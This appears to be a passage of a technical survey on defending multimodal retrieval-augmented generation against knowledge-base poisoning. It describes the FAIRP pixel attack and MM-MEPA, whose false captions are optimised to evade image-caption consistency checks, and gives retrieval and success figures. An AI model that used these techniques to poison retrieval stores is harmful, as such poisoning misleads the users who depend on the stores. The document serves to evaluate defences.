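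The classifier had trained only on mismatched photographs, and training on false captions helps somewhat. In *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model rewrite true news captions into plausible false ones. They then trained a network to predict the true caption's embedding from the image and the false caption. Their detector uses this prediction as an additional input because, they reasoned, a large difference between it and the given caption suggests tampering. Without any outside evidence, the detector distinguished true from out-of-context pairs in VERITE with 76.3% accuracy, and true from miscaptioned pairs with 66.0%, where guessing would give 50%. They attribute the gap to miscaptioning being subtle, since it may change only a name, date, place or action.

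More recent systems add evidence from the web. Ni reports a macro-F1 score of 91.2% on NewsCLIPpings but 75.8% on VERITE, with both kinds of false pair counted together. Macro-F1 averages performance on true and false pairs. On XFacta, a benchmark that also includes manipulated images, the score was 85.2%. Real miscaptioned images thus remain harder to detect than artificial mismatches, even with web evidence.

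High benchmark scores may also reflect how the benchmark was built. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a benchmark in Nepali and English, found that the text alone was often enough to identify the right answer, largely because of how the dataset was constructed. *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that detectors tend to perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of news. Operators should test one of these detectors on their own collection before adopting it.

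### True captions that score low

A news caption usually explains why a picture matters and leaves the reader to see what it shows. *Good News, Everyone! Context driven entity-aware captioning for news images* (2019) contrasts news captions, which are full of the names of people and places, with the generic descriptions in common captioning datasets. In the *New York Times* collection that Hessel and colleagues used, 95% of captions contain at least one name. The true caption of the home on the Junior League tour also gives a date, May 7, which the photograph can't confirm either.

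The picture may also omit people the caption names. Luo and colleagues describe a false caption that places Mitt Romney and Rand Paul at a rally, paired with a photograph of Romney alone. A check that penalised every such absence would also flag many true captions, because news captions often name people who are not in the picture. Television news poses a similar problem. *A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many frames show only a reporter or a studio, so CLIPScore reflects the general setting more than the caption's accuracy.

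In another experiment, Hessel and colleagues compared literal descriptions with livelier comments that people had written in a given mood, such as dramatic or sympathetic. Human judges found the comments more engaging 65% of the time, but CLIPScore rated the literal descriptions higher 80% of the time. CLIPScore wasn't necessarily wrong, since the judges were rating engagement, not truth. But if a store contains reviews, commentary or historical notes, some honest entries will probably score below plain descriptions.

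Names and dates don't always lower the score. In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024) used nearly 97,000 images, each paired with a description meant to replace the picture for people who can't see it and a caption meant to add information. For a photograph of Jimi Hendrix, the description mentions his electric guitar, while the caption gives his name, the Fillmore East and a date in 1968. Unmodified CLIP scored the description higher for 49.4% of the images, about what chance would produce. Such captions may have done as well as descriptions because CLIP learned from web text, where names often accompany pictures.

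Edemacu and Shokri likewise found that the true captions in their two benchmarks scored well above 0.2 on average with all four retrievers. But the false rejection rate depends on the lowest scores, and an average is a poor guide to those. A stricter threshold can reject many true news captions. The true pairs in the balanced NewsCLIPpings subset had a median similarity of 0.27 with the larger CLIP model that Papadopoulos and colleagues used, so a cut-off of 0.28, which LAION-5B's developers applied with a smaller model, would reject more than half of them.

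### Harm without a false caption

Poisoned entries can have true captions, so even the premise that poisoned text is false does not always hold. FAIRP, the pixel-only attack that Ju and colleagues published in November 2026, uses true captions that the knowledge base generates itself. For each question, they added three altered, unrelated pictures to a store of 481,782 entries. They tuned the alterations to raise the pictures' rank and preserve their captions. For 89.8% of the pictures, the captioning model generated exactly the same caption before and after the alteration.

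The attack does its damage by displacing relevant entries. The retriever passes three entries to the generator, so three irrelevant ones can fill every place. In one example, the system correctly identified a plant as *Vitis labrusca*, a species of grape, when the store was clean, but answered "Unknown" after the attack. Since any wrong answer counts as a success, the 77.6% average success rate measures how often the attack prevented a right answer, not how often it produced a specific false answer chosen by the attacker.

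In a test with SigLIP that ranked entries by image alone, a single altered picture reached the top three for every question but caused a wrong answer in only 22.8% of the eligible cases. With three altered pictures, the figure rose to 95.2%. The generator could often answer from the remaining good evidence, but not when the altered pictures had displaced most or all of it. Unaltered pictures and pictures with random noise never reached the top three, so adding irrelevant entries was not enough to displace the good evidence.

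Ju and colleagues also targeted groups of related questions. With 75 altered pictures for 25 groups, the average success rate was 51.6%. But pictures tuned to one retriever rarely worked on others, reaching the top three only 3% of the time. Searching with several rewordings of the question and merging the results reduced the success rate for single questions to 60.1%.

FAIRP shows that a faithful caption does not make an entry relevant. It doesn't show whether an embedding check would miss these entries, because Ju and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparing captions, not by computing cosine similarities. The attack moves a picture's embedding towards an unrelated question, which may also move it away from the embedding of the picture's own caption. A check that uses the retriever's own encoder might therefore flag some of the altered pictures. A check that uses a different encoder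 would probably accept them, because the alterations transfer poorly between encoders and the caption still describes the picture. Neither check would measure the property that the attack exploits, because the consistency score leaves out the user's question. Ju and colleagues recommend checking that retrieved evidence bears on the question, as well as that image and caption agree.

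## Why embedding similarity overlooks small falsehoods

CLIP often misses caption errors that are plainly visible in the image. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh et al., 2024) gives the example of a photograph with brown grass. CLIP scored it 0.236 with the caption "brown grass" and 0.240 with "blue grass". No threshold can accept the true caption and reject the false one, because the false one scores higher.

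Small errors like this usually lower the score, but by too little to be useful. Kamath and colleagues tested CLIP on 27,443 captions from an existing benchmark, each paired with a false version that differs in one word or phrase, such as "cutting board next to pan" and "cutting board far from pan". CLIP gave the true caption the higher score 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. True captions averaged 0.234 and false ones 0.226. If both groups of scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04, as in the earlier worked example, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the true captions would catch only about 7% of the false ones.

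### What contrastive training rewards

Embedding similarity overlooks small falsehoods largely because of contrastive training, the method used to train CLIP to match images with captions. Given a batch of images and captions, the model has to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the right choices, and each training step adjusts both encoders to reduce this loss.

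In contrastive training, the wrong captions for an image are the captions of the other images in the batch. If one picture shows a horse eating grass, the others might show a wedding, a bridge and a pair of running shoes, so the word "horse" is enough to pick out the right caption. The model can do this without learning which is eating which, because no caption in the batch reads "the grass is eating the horse".

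Some invented numbers show how little the model gains from learning more. Suppose a batch has 1,000 captions, the right one scores 0.30, the other 999 score 0.15 and the temperature is 0.01. The probability of the right caption is

P = 1 / (1 + 999 · e^(−0.15/0.01)) ≈ 0.9997

The loss for this image is −ln P, or about 0.0003, so training has almost nothing left to correct. If a wrong caption were nearly identical to the right one and also scored 0.30, P would drop to about 0.5 and the loss would rise to 0.69, more than 2,000 times as high. But *PHyCLIP* (2025) notes that typical datasets contain few near-duplicate pairs, so models that ignore details can still do well at retrieval.

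The word "grass" is usually enough to separate a picture of a lawn from everything else in the training batch, whatever colour the lawn is. Captions also name objects more often than they describe them, and they rarely mention what is missing from a picture. The model therefore gets little training on attributes and even less on negation.

### Captions as bags of words

*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), an early large study of this weakness, introduced ARO, a benchmark with more than 50,000 test cases. In many of them, a model must choose between two captions that contain the same words in a different order. Some swap the objects in a relation, turning "the horse is eating the grass" into "the grass is eating the horse". Others swap attributes, turning "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open cat and the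 crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 63% of the time for relations and 62% for attributes, against 50% for guessing. BLIP, another vision-language model, did much better on attributes, at 88%, but gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then asked why ordinary retrieval tests had not revealed the problem. They shuffled the words of every caption in two standard retrieval benchmarks, and in other runs cut each image into up to nine pieces and rearranged them. Most models lost only a little accuracy. A high retrieval score is therefore weak evidence that an encoder can tell who does what to whom.

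They compared this behaviour to a "bag of words", a representation that records which words a text contains but not their order. In its simplest form, the text embedding would be the sum of one vector per word:

f(t) = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / ‖w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ‖

If a caption's embedding is the sum of its word vectors, swapping two words doesn't change it, so a caption with a black jacket and a blue sky would get exactly the same score as one with a blue jacket and a black sky. Replacing a word changes the sum, but the effect shrinks as the caption gets longer. If all the word vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another, replacing one word in a caption of n words gives a cosine of (n − 1)/n between the original and the altered caption. That is 0.5 for two words and 0.9 for ten.

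Real encoders can be nearly additive. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested the text encoders of vision-language models on 5,000 word pairs such as "bird" and "swamp". The embedding of each pair was close to the sum of the two words' separate embeddings, almost as close as in Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector.

### Negation

A negated caption still mentions the negated object, so the word "armrests" in "a chair without armrests" can raise the caption's similarity to a picture of a chair that has them. Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, tested CLIP on 505 items from the "existence" part of VALSE, a benchmark of language understanding in vision-language models. Each item has a picture and two sentences, one true and one false, that differ only in negation, such as "There are no people" and "There are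 people". CLIP scored the true sentence higher 68.6% of the time.

CLIP's two scores often differed very little. Quantmeyer and colleagues sorted 490 items by this difference, and in 295 of them it was at most one point on CLIP's output scale. Since CLIP divides cosines by a temperature of about 0.01, one point corresponds to a difference of about 0.01 in cosine similarity. An operator could hardly set a threshold within such a narrow gap. The researchers also warn that the benchmark has limits as a test of language understanding, so the exact accuracy matters less than how far it falls below 100%.

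Words such as "no" do affect the text encoder's output. Quantmeyer and colleagues traced the effect of "no" through the encoder to its final layer by copying internal activations from a negated sentence into the processing of an otherwise identical positive one. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" shifts an embedding by 31% of its length, in a similar direction for different concepts. The paper concludes that the embedding contains the negation and that the failure arises when the model compares text with images.

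*Know-Thy-Not* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why the comparison fails. In simplified form, suppose the embedding of "a room without a dog" is a weighted sum of a room vector and a dog vector. Its similarity to an image is then proportional to

a · (similarity to "room") + b · (similarity to "dog")

The score would penalise pictures that contain a dog only if b were negative, and *Know-Thy-Not* proves that contrastive training provides no gradient towards a negative value. An earlier correction removes the dog direction from the text embedding, which brings b to about zero. The score is then about the same whether or not a dog is present, so it doesn't penalise a false claim that there is no dog.

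### Where the information gets lost

An encoder might confuse "red cube and blue sphere" with "blue cube and red sphere" because it never recorded which colour belongs to which shape, or because it recorded this in a form that the comparison between text and image can't use. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) designed experiments to distinguish between these explanations in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*.

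Researchers first tested whether CLIP could match computer-generated pictures of two objects to the correct caption rather than one with the attributes swapped. Its accuracy on three datasets was 0.56, 0.51 and 0.50, roughly chance. They then froze the encoders and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict one fact each from an embedding. One probe might predict the colour of the cube from the image embedding alone, and another from the text embedding alone. The test scenes contained combinations absent from the probes' training data.

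The image probes reached 0.95 to 0.99 accuracy and the text probes 0.99 to 1.00, where guessing would give 0.12 or 0.25, so both kinds of embedding contained information about which attributes belonged to which objects. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained control encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on those embeddings reached only 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text, so vector length alone does not explain the high scores. Accuracy on image embeddings fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 as the number of objects in the picture grew.

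The two encoders evidently record the link between colour and shape along different directions. On one dataset, the cosine similarity between the weights of the image and text probes was only 0.20. A cosine score between an image and a caption adds up their agreement along shared directions, so it misses information that the two encoders store along different ones.

A simple repair follows from this diagnosis. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied every text embedding by a learned matrix A and compared the result with the image embedding as usual:

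s_A(I, t) = cos(f_img(I), A · f_text(t))

Training the matrix A to score true captions above versions with swapped attributes raised accuracy on unseen artificial scenes from between 0.50 and 0.58 to between 0.94 and 0.97, and raised the similarity of the probes from 0.20 to 0.75. The gains were smaller on real photographs. A matrix trained on ordinary captioned photographs raised accuracy only from 0.63 to 0.69 on ARO's attribute test, but from 0.63 to 0.82 on its relation test. An operator could apply such a matrix to stored embeddings without re-encoding anything, but recognition of single objects would get slightly worse and the operator would have to set a new threshold.

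### Training on near-miss captions

Another repair is to create the missing near-duplicates. Yuksekgonul and colleagues generated a false version of each caption by swapping its nouns, adjectives or other parts, and added these "hard negatives" to the batch. They also added images that closely resembled those already in it. CLIP then had to distinguish each true caption from a false one made of the same words. The resulting model, NegCLIP, raised scores from 63% to 81% on ARO's relation tests and from 62% to 71% on its attribute tests, with no substantial loss on standard tests.

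Kamath and colleagues found a serious side effect of such training. They added a third caption to each test item, a "hard positive" that rewords the true caption without changing its meaning. A model passes only if it scores both true captions above the false one. The photograph of the grass shows what can go wrong:

| Caption | True? | Original CLIP | After training on hard negatives | After training on hard negatives and hard positives |
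|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" | Yes | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" | No | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" | Yes | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

After training on hard negatives, the true caption with "brown" scored above the false one with "blue", as intended, but the caption with "chestnut", which was also true, scored below both. Across the replacement tests, a model called DAC-LLM chose the true caption over the false one 87.6% of the time, far more often than CLIP. When Kamath and colleagues required both true captions to score above the false one, DAC-LLM's accuracy fell to 48.9%, barely above CLIP's 46.8%, while people scored 97%.

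Kamath and colleagues trace this oversensitivity to the training examples. Every altered caption in them was false, so the model could succeed by detecting signs of alteration instead of comparing the caption with the picture. In a consistency check, this would cause more false alarms on accurate captions with unusual wording. DAC-LLM also gave true captions a lower average score than CLIP did (0.160 compared with 0.234), so an operator who kept a threshold of 0.20 would reject most of them. A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because harmless rewordings averaged 0.131, slightly below the 0.134 average for false captions.

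Kamath and colleagues therefore trained CLIP on 591,753 original captions, each paired with one altered caption that was false (a hard negative) and one that was still true (a hard positive). The share of replacement tests in which both true captions scored higher than the false one rose from 46.8% to 58.0%. Training on reworded phrases did not help with reordered ones, or the reverse, so a training set has to cover each type of harmless change separately.

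After this training, the model ranks captions better, but a check with a fixed threshold improves only slightly. True captions scored 0.232 on average and false ones 0.220, a gap of 0.012 instead of 0.008. Under the same assumptions as before, a check that wrongly flags 5% of true captions would catch about 9% of false ones, up from 7%.

*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) confirms the problem with hard negatives. It compared methods on SugarCrepe, a benchmark with fluent false captions, and on SugarCrepe++, which adds a second true caption to each item. Methods that relied on specially made hard negatives did substantially worse on SugarCrepe++. The paper instead proposes extra training objectives that focus on individual concepts in ordinary captions.

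Researchers have tried much the same approach for negation. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), existing fixes mostly train on artificial negated captions, written from templates or generated by other models. *HANCLIP* (2026) found that many modern models still perform near chance on questions about negated captions. Its own training helped more with captions that combine a positive and a negative statement than with purely negative ones. Even a complete solution for negation would not help with false captions that make only positive claims.

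### DSPrompt

*DSPrompt*, a defence by Liu, Lai and colleagues (August 2026), trains the retriever against poisoned entries. It inserts a few learned vectors, called soft prompts, into each layer of CLIP's image and text encoders and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training uses two opposing programs. One makes small changes to an image's pixels and pairs the image with hostile text so that the entry ranks high for a question. The other adjusts the soft prompts to lower that entry's rank while keeping the embeddings of clean entries close to their original positions.

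DSPrompt worked well against three published attacks. For the attack used in its training, the share of questions with a poisoned entry in first place fell from 82.3% to 6.7% on a collection of scene photographs. Its training did not include Poisoned-MRAG's clean-label attack, which keeps image and text matched. Against that attack, the first-place share fell from 100% to 18%, and the attack success rate, the share of questions that got the attacker's answer, fell from 60% to 12%. RoCLIP, which re-ranks entries by how well image and text agree, reduced the first-place share only to 83%. DSPrompt increased the average time per question from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds.

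These results provide little evidence about small falsehoods in captions. Liu, Lai and colleagues describe DSPrompt as a way to make the encoder less sensitive to tiny pixel changes that mean nothing to a human viewer. A genuine photograph with one wrong word in its caption contains no such changes. They did not test DSPrompt on unaltered photographs with plain false captions, and nothing in its training rewards the model for distinguishing brown grass from blue grass.

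### How current embedding models score

Newer encoders make fewer of these mistakes but still make many. For *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026), Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues tested 15 models in September 2026. They split detailed captions into short statements about one object, attribute or relation, such as "There is a dark brown sofa". Each model then had to choose between each statement and a version with one detail changed. They call accuracy on this task recognition. The table lists recognition beside accuracy on SugarCrepe. Guessing would give 50% on either test.

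| Model | How it scores a caption | SugarCrepe | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Embedding similarity | 81.0% | 69.5% |
| CE-CLIP (CLIP trained on hard negatives) | Embedding similarity | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | Embedding similarity | 84.4% | 74.2% |
| PE-CLIP | Embedding similarity | 88.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Answers yes or no about the image | 94.7% | 89.8% |

SigLIP 2 and PE-CLIP chose the wrong statement about a quarter of the time, even when it contained only one detail to verify. Long captions are therefore not the whole problem. To measure the extra difficulty they cause, Gandhi and colleagues made the same change inside the full caption and calculated the share of recognition that the model lost:

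Δ = 1 − (accuracy within the full caption / accuracy on short statements)

This loss averaged only 2.9% for SigLIP 2, though it rose sharply for the most complex captions. A better benchmark score can come with a greater weakness on full captions. CE-CLIP improved the most on SugarCrepe of all the modified CLIP models, but its loss was 3.7%, compared with 2.3% for the original CLIP.

Gandhi and colleagues also found that details of the same kind interfere with one another. A model becomes worse at spotting a wrong attribute as the caption gains more attributes, while extra objects or relations matter much less. Adding details of the same kind also brought the text embeddings of the true and false captions closer together. If this carries over to real listings, a wrong colour will be harder to detect in a product description that lists several colours and materials. The study's captions were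 artificial, so an operator would need to test this on real ones.

Developers build many recent embedding models by taking a vision-language model that can already answer questions about pictures and training it to compress its input into a single vector. *SAIL-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) credits this design with a better understanding of how the parts of a scene relate. The SugarCrepe results in *UniME-V2* (2025), which cover false captions that replace a detail, swap two details or add one, are less encouraging.

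| Embedding model | Starting point | Replace | Swap | Add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-L | Separate image and text encoders | 79.5% | 62.7% | 74.9% |
| EVA-CLIP, 8 billion parameters | Separate image and text encoders | 85.9% | 70.3% | 86.7% |
| VLM2Vec, 7 billion | Qwen2-VL | 70.0% | 51.7% | 72.2% |
| UniME-V2, 7 billion | Qwen2-VL | 77.8% | 62.2% | 79.0% |
| UniME-V2, 7 billion | LLaVA-OneVision | 88.6% | 73.7% | 90.5% |

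VLM2Vec did worse than the much smaller OpenCLIP on all three tests and was close to guessing on swaps. UniME-V2 used better hard negatives and a vision-language model to grade how well each candidate matched. Its LLaVA-OneVision version was the best embedding model in the comparison but chose the wrong caption for about a quarter of the swaps. The starting model and training data evidently matter more than whether the embedding model began as a vision-language model.

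Embedding similarity may overlook small falsehoods partly because each image is compressed into a single vector. *ReMatch* (2025) argues that a single vector can't hold all the fine detail of an image, and that training a vision-language model to produce such a vector can disrupt its ability to connect words with parts of the picture. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) found that strong retrieval scores don't guarantee that an embedding preserves the details a generator needs.

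The reranking experiment in *UniME-V2* supports this explanation. With embeddings alone, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL version averaged 73.0% on SugarCrepe. A reranker of similar size then processed the image together with the five best captions and raised the average to 94.8%. An operator who wants to catch wrong colours or swapped details is therefore likely to gain more from using a vision-language model to check the image and caption together than from switching embedding models.

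## Captions close to both the query and the image

Edemacu and Shokri tested the consistency check against false captions designed to pass it. Their attack, MM-MEPA, pairs unaltered photographs with captions that give a wrong answer to a user's question. Each caption is relevant to the question and matches its photograph about as well as a true caption would.

### An attack that anticipates the check

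Edemacu and Shokri formulate the attacker's task as a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise cos(f_text(t), q) subject to cos(f_text(t), v) ≥ τ

Here t is the planted caption, q is the embedding of the user's question, v is the embedding of the image and τ is a threshold. The attacker wants the caption to be as close to the question as possible, because that raises its rank, but its similarity to the image only has to reach τ.

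The constraint is the acceptance rule of a consistency check, so a caption that satisfies it with the operator's own encoder and threshold passes by definition. The check can therefore help only if meeting the constraint weakens the attack, for instance by forcing the attacker to use captions that rank lower or mislead the generator less often. The formula also doesn't require the caption to be false, so the attacker must still write one that states a wrong answer the generator will repeat.

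### Why the constraint costs so little

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so embeddings can be pictured as points on the surface of a sphere. If the image is at the north pole, the check passes every caption in a cap around it. A threshold of 0.20 puts the edge of the cap 78.5 degrees from the pole, at latitude 11.5 degrees north, so the cap covers most of the northern hemisphere.

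Suppose the question and the image have a similarity of 0.25. The question is then 75.5 degrees from the pole, inside the cap. Even a caption with the same embedding as the question would pass, so the constraint doesn't limit the attacker. Raising the threshold to 0.30 shrinks the cap to 72.5 degrees and leaves the question just outside. The attacker's best remaining point is on the edge of the cap, 3 degrees from the question, with a similarity of cos 3° ≈ 0.9986 to it.

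The same calculation works for other values. Let ρ be the similarity between the question and the image. If ρ is at least τ, the highest similarity to the question that the constraint allows is 1. Otherwise it is

ρτ + √(1 − ρ²) · √(1 − τ²)

| Threshold τ | Best similarity to the question if ρ = 0.10 | Best similarity to the question if ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.979 | 0.9986 |
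| 0.40 | 0.952 | 0.987 |
| 0.50 | 0.912 | 0.964 |

Hessel and colleagues rarely saw a caption score above 0.4 with its own photograph. A threshold of 0.40 would therefore reject nearly every true caption in a store that uses their version of CLIP, but a vector with a similarity of 0.987 to the question could still pass.

A caption's vector can be close to both the query and the image because the squares of a unit vector's components add up to 1. A caption with a similarity of 0.30 to the image has 0.30², or 9%, of that total in the image's direction, which leaves 91% free to match the query. Even true captions have low similarity to their images, so any threshold they can pass constrains only a small share of the total.

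According to *Cross the Gap* (2025), CLIP's training loss places texts that express the same idea at a certain distance from a matching image but does not constrain how close those texts are to one another. If the image is the pole of a globe, a consistency score gives a caption's latitude but not its longitude, so a true caption and a false one can have the same score. Geometrically, two captions that both score 0.25 with an image could have any cosine with each other from −0.875 to 1.

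### Real sentences fall short of the ideal

The figures in the table are upper bounds because they are calculated as if an attacker could choose any point on the sphere. A real attacker has to write a sentence, and sentence embeddings crowd together in a narrow cone. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have an average cosine of about 0, but in *Mind the Gap*, Liang and colleagues measured an average of 0.51 between captions. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) found averages of around 0.3 within each modality.

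*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) examined the embeddings before CLIP scales them to length 1. Images and texts each form a tilted ellipsoid shell centred well away from the origin, largely because a few coordinates have a strong offset. An attacker can't change such shared features much by choosing different words. When the threshold exceeds ρ, the ideal vector also lies on the path from the question towards the image, so it points into the gap between the two cones, which may contain no sentence embeddings.

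The bound is exact in one case, when the question itself scores above the threshold with the image. The question, used as a caption, then has a similarity of 1 to the query. That caption would not mislead anyone, and adding a false answer to it would change its embedding somewhat.

The attacker doesn't need the ideal vector. In the furniture example, the true caption had a similarity of 0.70 to the shopper's question. If the false caption is attached to the same photograph, both entries get the same image score, and the false one ranks higher if its text similarity is above 0.70. The range between 0.70 and 0.9986 is wide enough that many ordinary sentences could fall within it, but experiments are needed to measure how often an attacker finds one.

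### Retrieval and answers under attack

Edemacu and Shokri used GPT-4.1 mini to write one false caption for each of their 230 MultimodalQA questions and 2,511 WebQA questions. They planted these captions in the store and left all images unchanged. They tested CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open replication of CLIP), SigLIP and Meta's FLAVA as retrievers, and BLIP-2 and LLaVA as answer generators. The figures in brackets are percentage-point changes from a store without the false captions.

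| Benchmark and retriever | True entry retrieved | False caption retrieved | Accuracy, BLIP-2 | Attack success, BLIP-2 | Attack success, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 57.4% (−39) | 40.4% | 31.3% (−13.5) | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA, FLAVA | 44.3% (−25) | 38.3% | 26.1% (−11.7) | 48.0% | 36.6% |
| MultimodalQA, OpenCLIP | 55.7% (−42) | 43.5% | 29.1% (−15.7) | 53.0% | 40.1% |
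| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 1.3% (−14) | 86.5% | 7.4% (−21.7) | 91.6% | 73.3% |
| WebQA, CLIP | 52.8% (−13) | 89.1% | 5.8% (−30.2) | 64.5% | 52.4% |
| WebQA, FLAVA | 54.1% (−14) | 89.1% | 6.1% (−30.7) | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 64.8% (−13) | 94.1% | 4.5% (−30.0) | 66.7% | 54.7% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 14.3% (−1) | 11.4% | 28.1% (−4.3) | 25.4% | 24.2% |

On MultimodalQA, where the generator receives a single entry, CLIP retrieved the true entry for 57.4% of questions and the false one for 40.4%. Almost every false caption retrieved took the place of a true entry. The true caption still ranked first more often, although its writer had no particular question in mind. Accuracy fell by less than the loss of true entries would suggest, so BLIP-2 evidently answered some questions correctly after receiving the false caption, perhaps from the photograph or from what it had learned in training.

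On WebQA, where both a true and a false entry can be retrieved, CLIP, FLAVA and OpenCLIP retrieved the false caption for about nine in ten questions. Recall of the true entry fell by only 13 or 14 points, but accuracy fell by 30 points, to around 5%. Missing evidence can't account for most of that loss, so in many cases the generator must have received a correct entry and still given a different answer.

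LLaVA repeated the false answer less often than BLIP-2 in every configuration, but still did so in more than half of the WebQA cases with the three retrievers that worked well. Both generators date from 2023, and newer models might more often detect when a caption contradicts the photograph, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about harm to a current system. This doesn't affect the retrieval figures or the similarity between images and captions, since neither uses the generator.

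### The 91% figure

The 91.6% success rate that Edemacu and Shokri emphasise is the highest but the least informative. It comes from SigLIP on MultimodalQA, where the retriever found the right entry for only 15.2% of questions before any attack. A false caption therefore had little competition, and almost any text that closely matches the question could rank first in such a system.

SigLIP's results on the two benchmarks are also hard to reconcile. It retrieved the false caption for 86.5% of questions on MultimodalQA but only 11.4% on WebQA, although the caption had two places to fill on WebQA and one on MultimodalQA. A set-up error might explain the difference. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* says that SigLIP needs its text padded to full length because it was trained that way. Skipping this step could distort the text embeddings, but nothing confirms that this happened in the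 experiment.

Without SigLIP, the success rates range from 36.6% to 53.0% on MultimodalQA and from 51.6% to 66.7% on WebQA. These rates are a better estimate of the danger to a working retriever, and they are still high for an attack that changes only text and plants one caption per question.

### Successes that the attack did not cause

Some of the remaining successes are coincidental word matches, which help explain why the success rate for CLIP and BLIP-2 on MultimodalQA (50.0%) exceeds the poisoned retrieval rate (40.4%).

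Part of this discrepancy arises because the figures cover different sets of questions. The retrieval and accuracy figures for MultimodalQA correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 230. Most of the success rates do not, but all of them correspond to whole numbers out of 202. Edemacu and Shokri apparently counted successes over 202 questions, so a rate of 50.0% means 101 successes. The system retrieved the false caption for at most 93 questions, so at least eight of those successes cannot have come from the caption. The same arithmetic gives at least nine for FLAVA and seven for OpenCLIP. The true numbers may be higher, because the generator may also have reached the same answer independently when the system did retrieve the caption.

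The headline rate of 91.6% is also based on the smaller set of questions, with 185 successes out of 202. If the other 28 questions yielded no successes, the rate over all 230 would be 80.4%.

The discrepancy is largest with SigLIP on WebQA, where BLIP-2's success rate was 25.4% but the system retrieved the false caption for only 11.4% of questions. If the success rate was calculated over all the questions, more than half of the successes were unrelated to the attack. Even if it was calculated over only half of the questions, some of the successes were unrelated.

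Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, propose a way to separate real effects from coincidences. They run each question four times, with and without the defence on both a clean and a poisoned store, and keep everything else fixed. An answer that matches the attacker's target on the clean store can't result from the poisoning. They also remove the poisoned passages from the generator's input without replacing them and run the question again. If the wrong answer disappears, the poisoned text was necessary for it.

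Their results for text-only systems show that the measured benefit of a defence can depend heavily on the scoring rule. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require several facts, they planted one poisoned passage and tested TrustRAG, a defence that filters passages and resolves conflicts between them. The attacker's target appeared in 60 of 100 answers both with and without the defence. But when a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the target, it counted 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it. TrustRAG's answers often mentioned the false claim to question or reject it.

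That error makes an attack look stronger than it is, as the coincidences in Edemacu and Shokri's count do, but the error can also go the other way. Dahal and Xiong also tested a simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The instruction raised the number of target answers on HotpotQA by 12 according to string matching, but by 26, from 35 to 61, according to the judge. Running MM-MEPA's questions on the clean store and counting how often the answers happened to match the planted captions would give a baseline to subtract.

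### Rewording the question

Edemacu and Shokri also tested whether rewording the questions would defeat the attack. They reasoned that a caption tailored to one phrasing might not rank high for another. They had GPT-4.1 mini paraphrase each question once and left the planted captions unchanged.

The attack worked almost as well when the questions were paraphrased. With CLIP and BLIP-2, its success rate fell from 50.0% to 48.5% on MultimodalQA and from 64.5% to 60.3% on WebQA. The system retrieved the false captions slightly more often than it did with the original questions. This is expected of retrievers that compare meanings, since a good paraphrase should have nearly the same embedding as the original question.

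With paraphrasing, accuracy with CLIP and BLIP-2 on MultimodalQA fell further, from 31.3% to 27.4%. Edemacu and Shokri compare both figures with the same clean-store accuracy of 44.8%, so some of the extra loss may come from the rewording itself. Paraphrasing also tests only how the caption relates to the question, not how well it fits the image.

### What the overlapping scores show

To test the consistency check, Edemacu and Shokri computed the cosine similarity between each correct image and its true caption, and between the same image and the planted caption. When they plotted the two sets of scores as smoothed curves, the curves overlapped heavily for all four retrievers. They describe the curves as nearly identical on MultimodalQA and found much the same on WebQA. They conclude that a simple similarity check is not a sufficient defence.

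If true and false captions have the same score distribution, a threshold flags the same share of each. At a false rejection rate of 5%, the operator of a store with 100,000 clean entries and 230 false ones would flag about 5,000 clean entries and 12 false ones. A random sample of the same size would contain about as many false entries.

A small difference remains, though, and Edemacu and Shokri report no detection or false rejection rates. How much this difference matters depends on the gap between the averages. The following table assumes two normal distributions with equal spread.

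| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | Shared area under the two curves | False captions caught at a 5% false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 13% |
| 1 | 62% | 26% |
| 2 | 32% | 64% |

Two curves that share 62% of their area look very much alike, but a check could still catch a quarter of the false captions. Edemacu and Shokri's description suggests a smaller gap between the curves than that. An operator would need the actual rates to decide whether the check is worth running as one signal among several.

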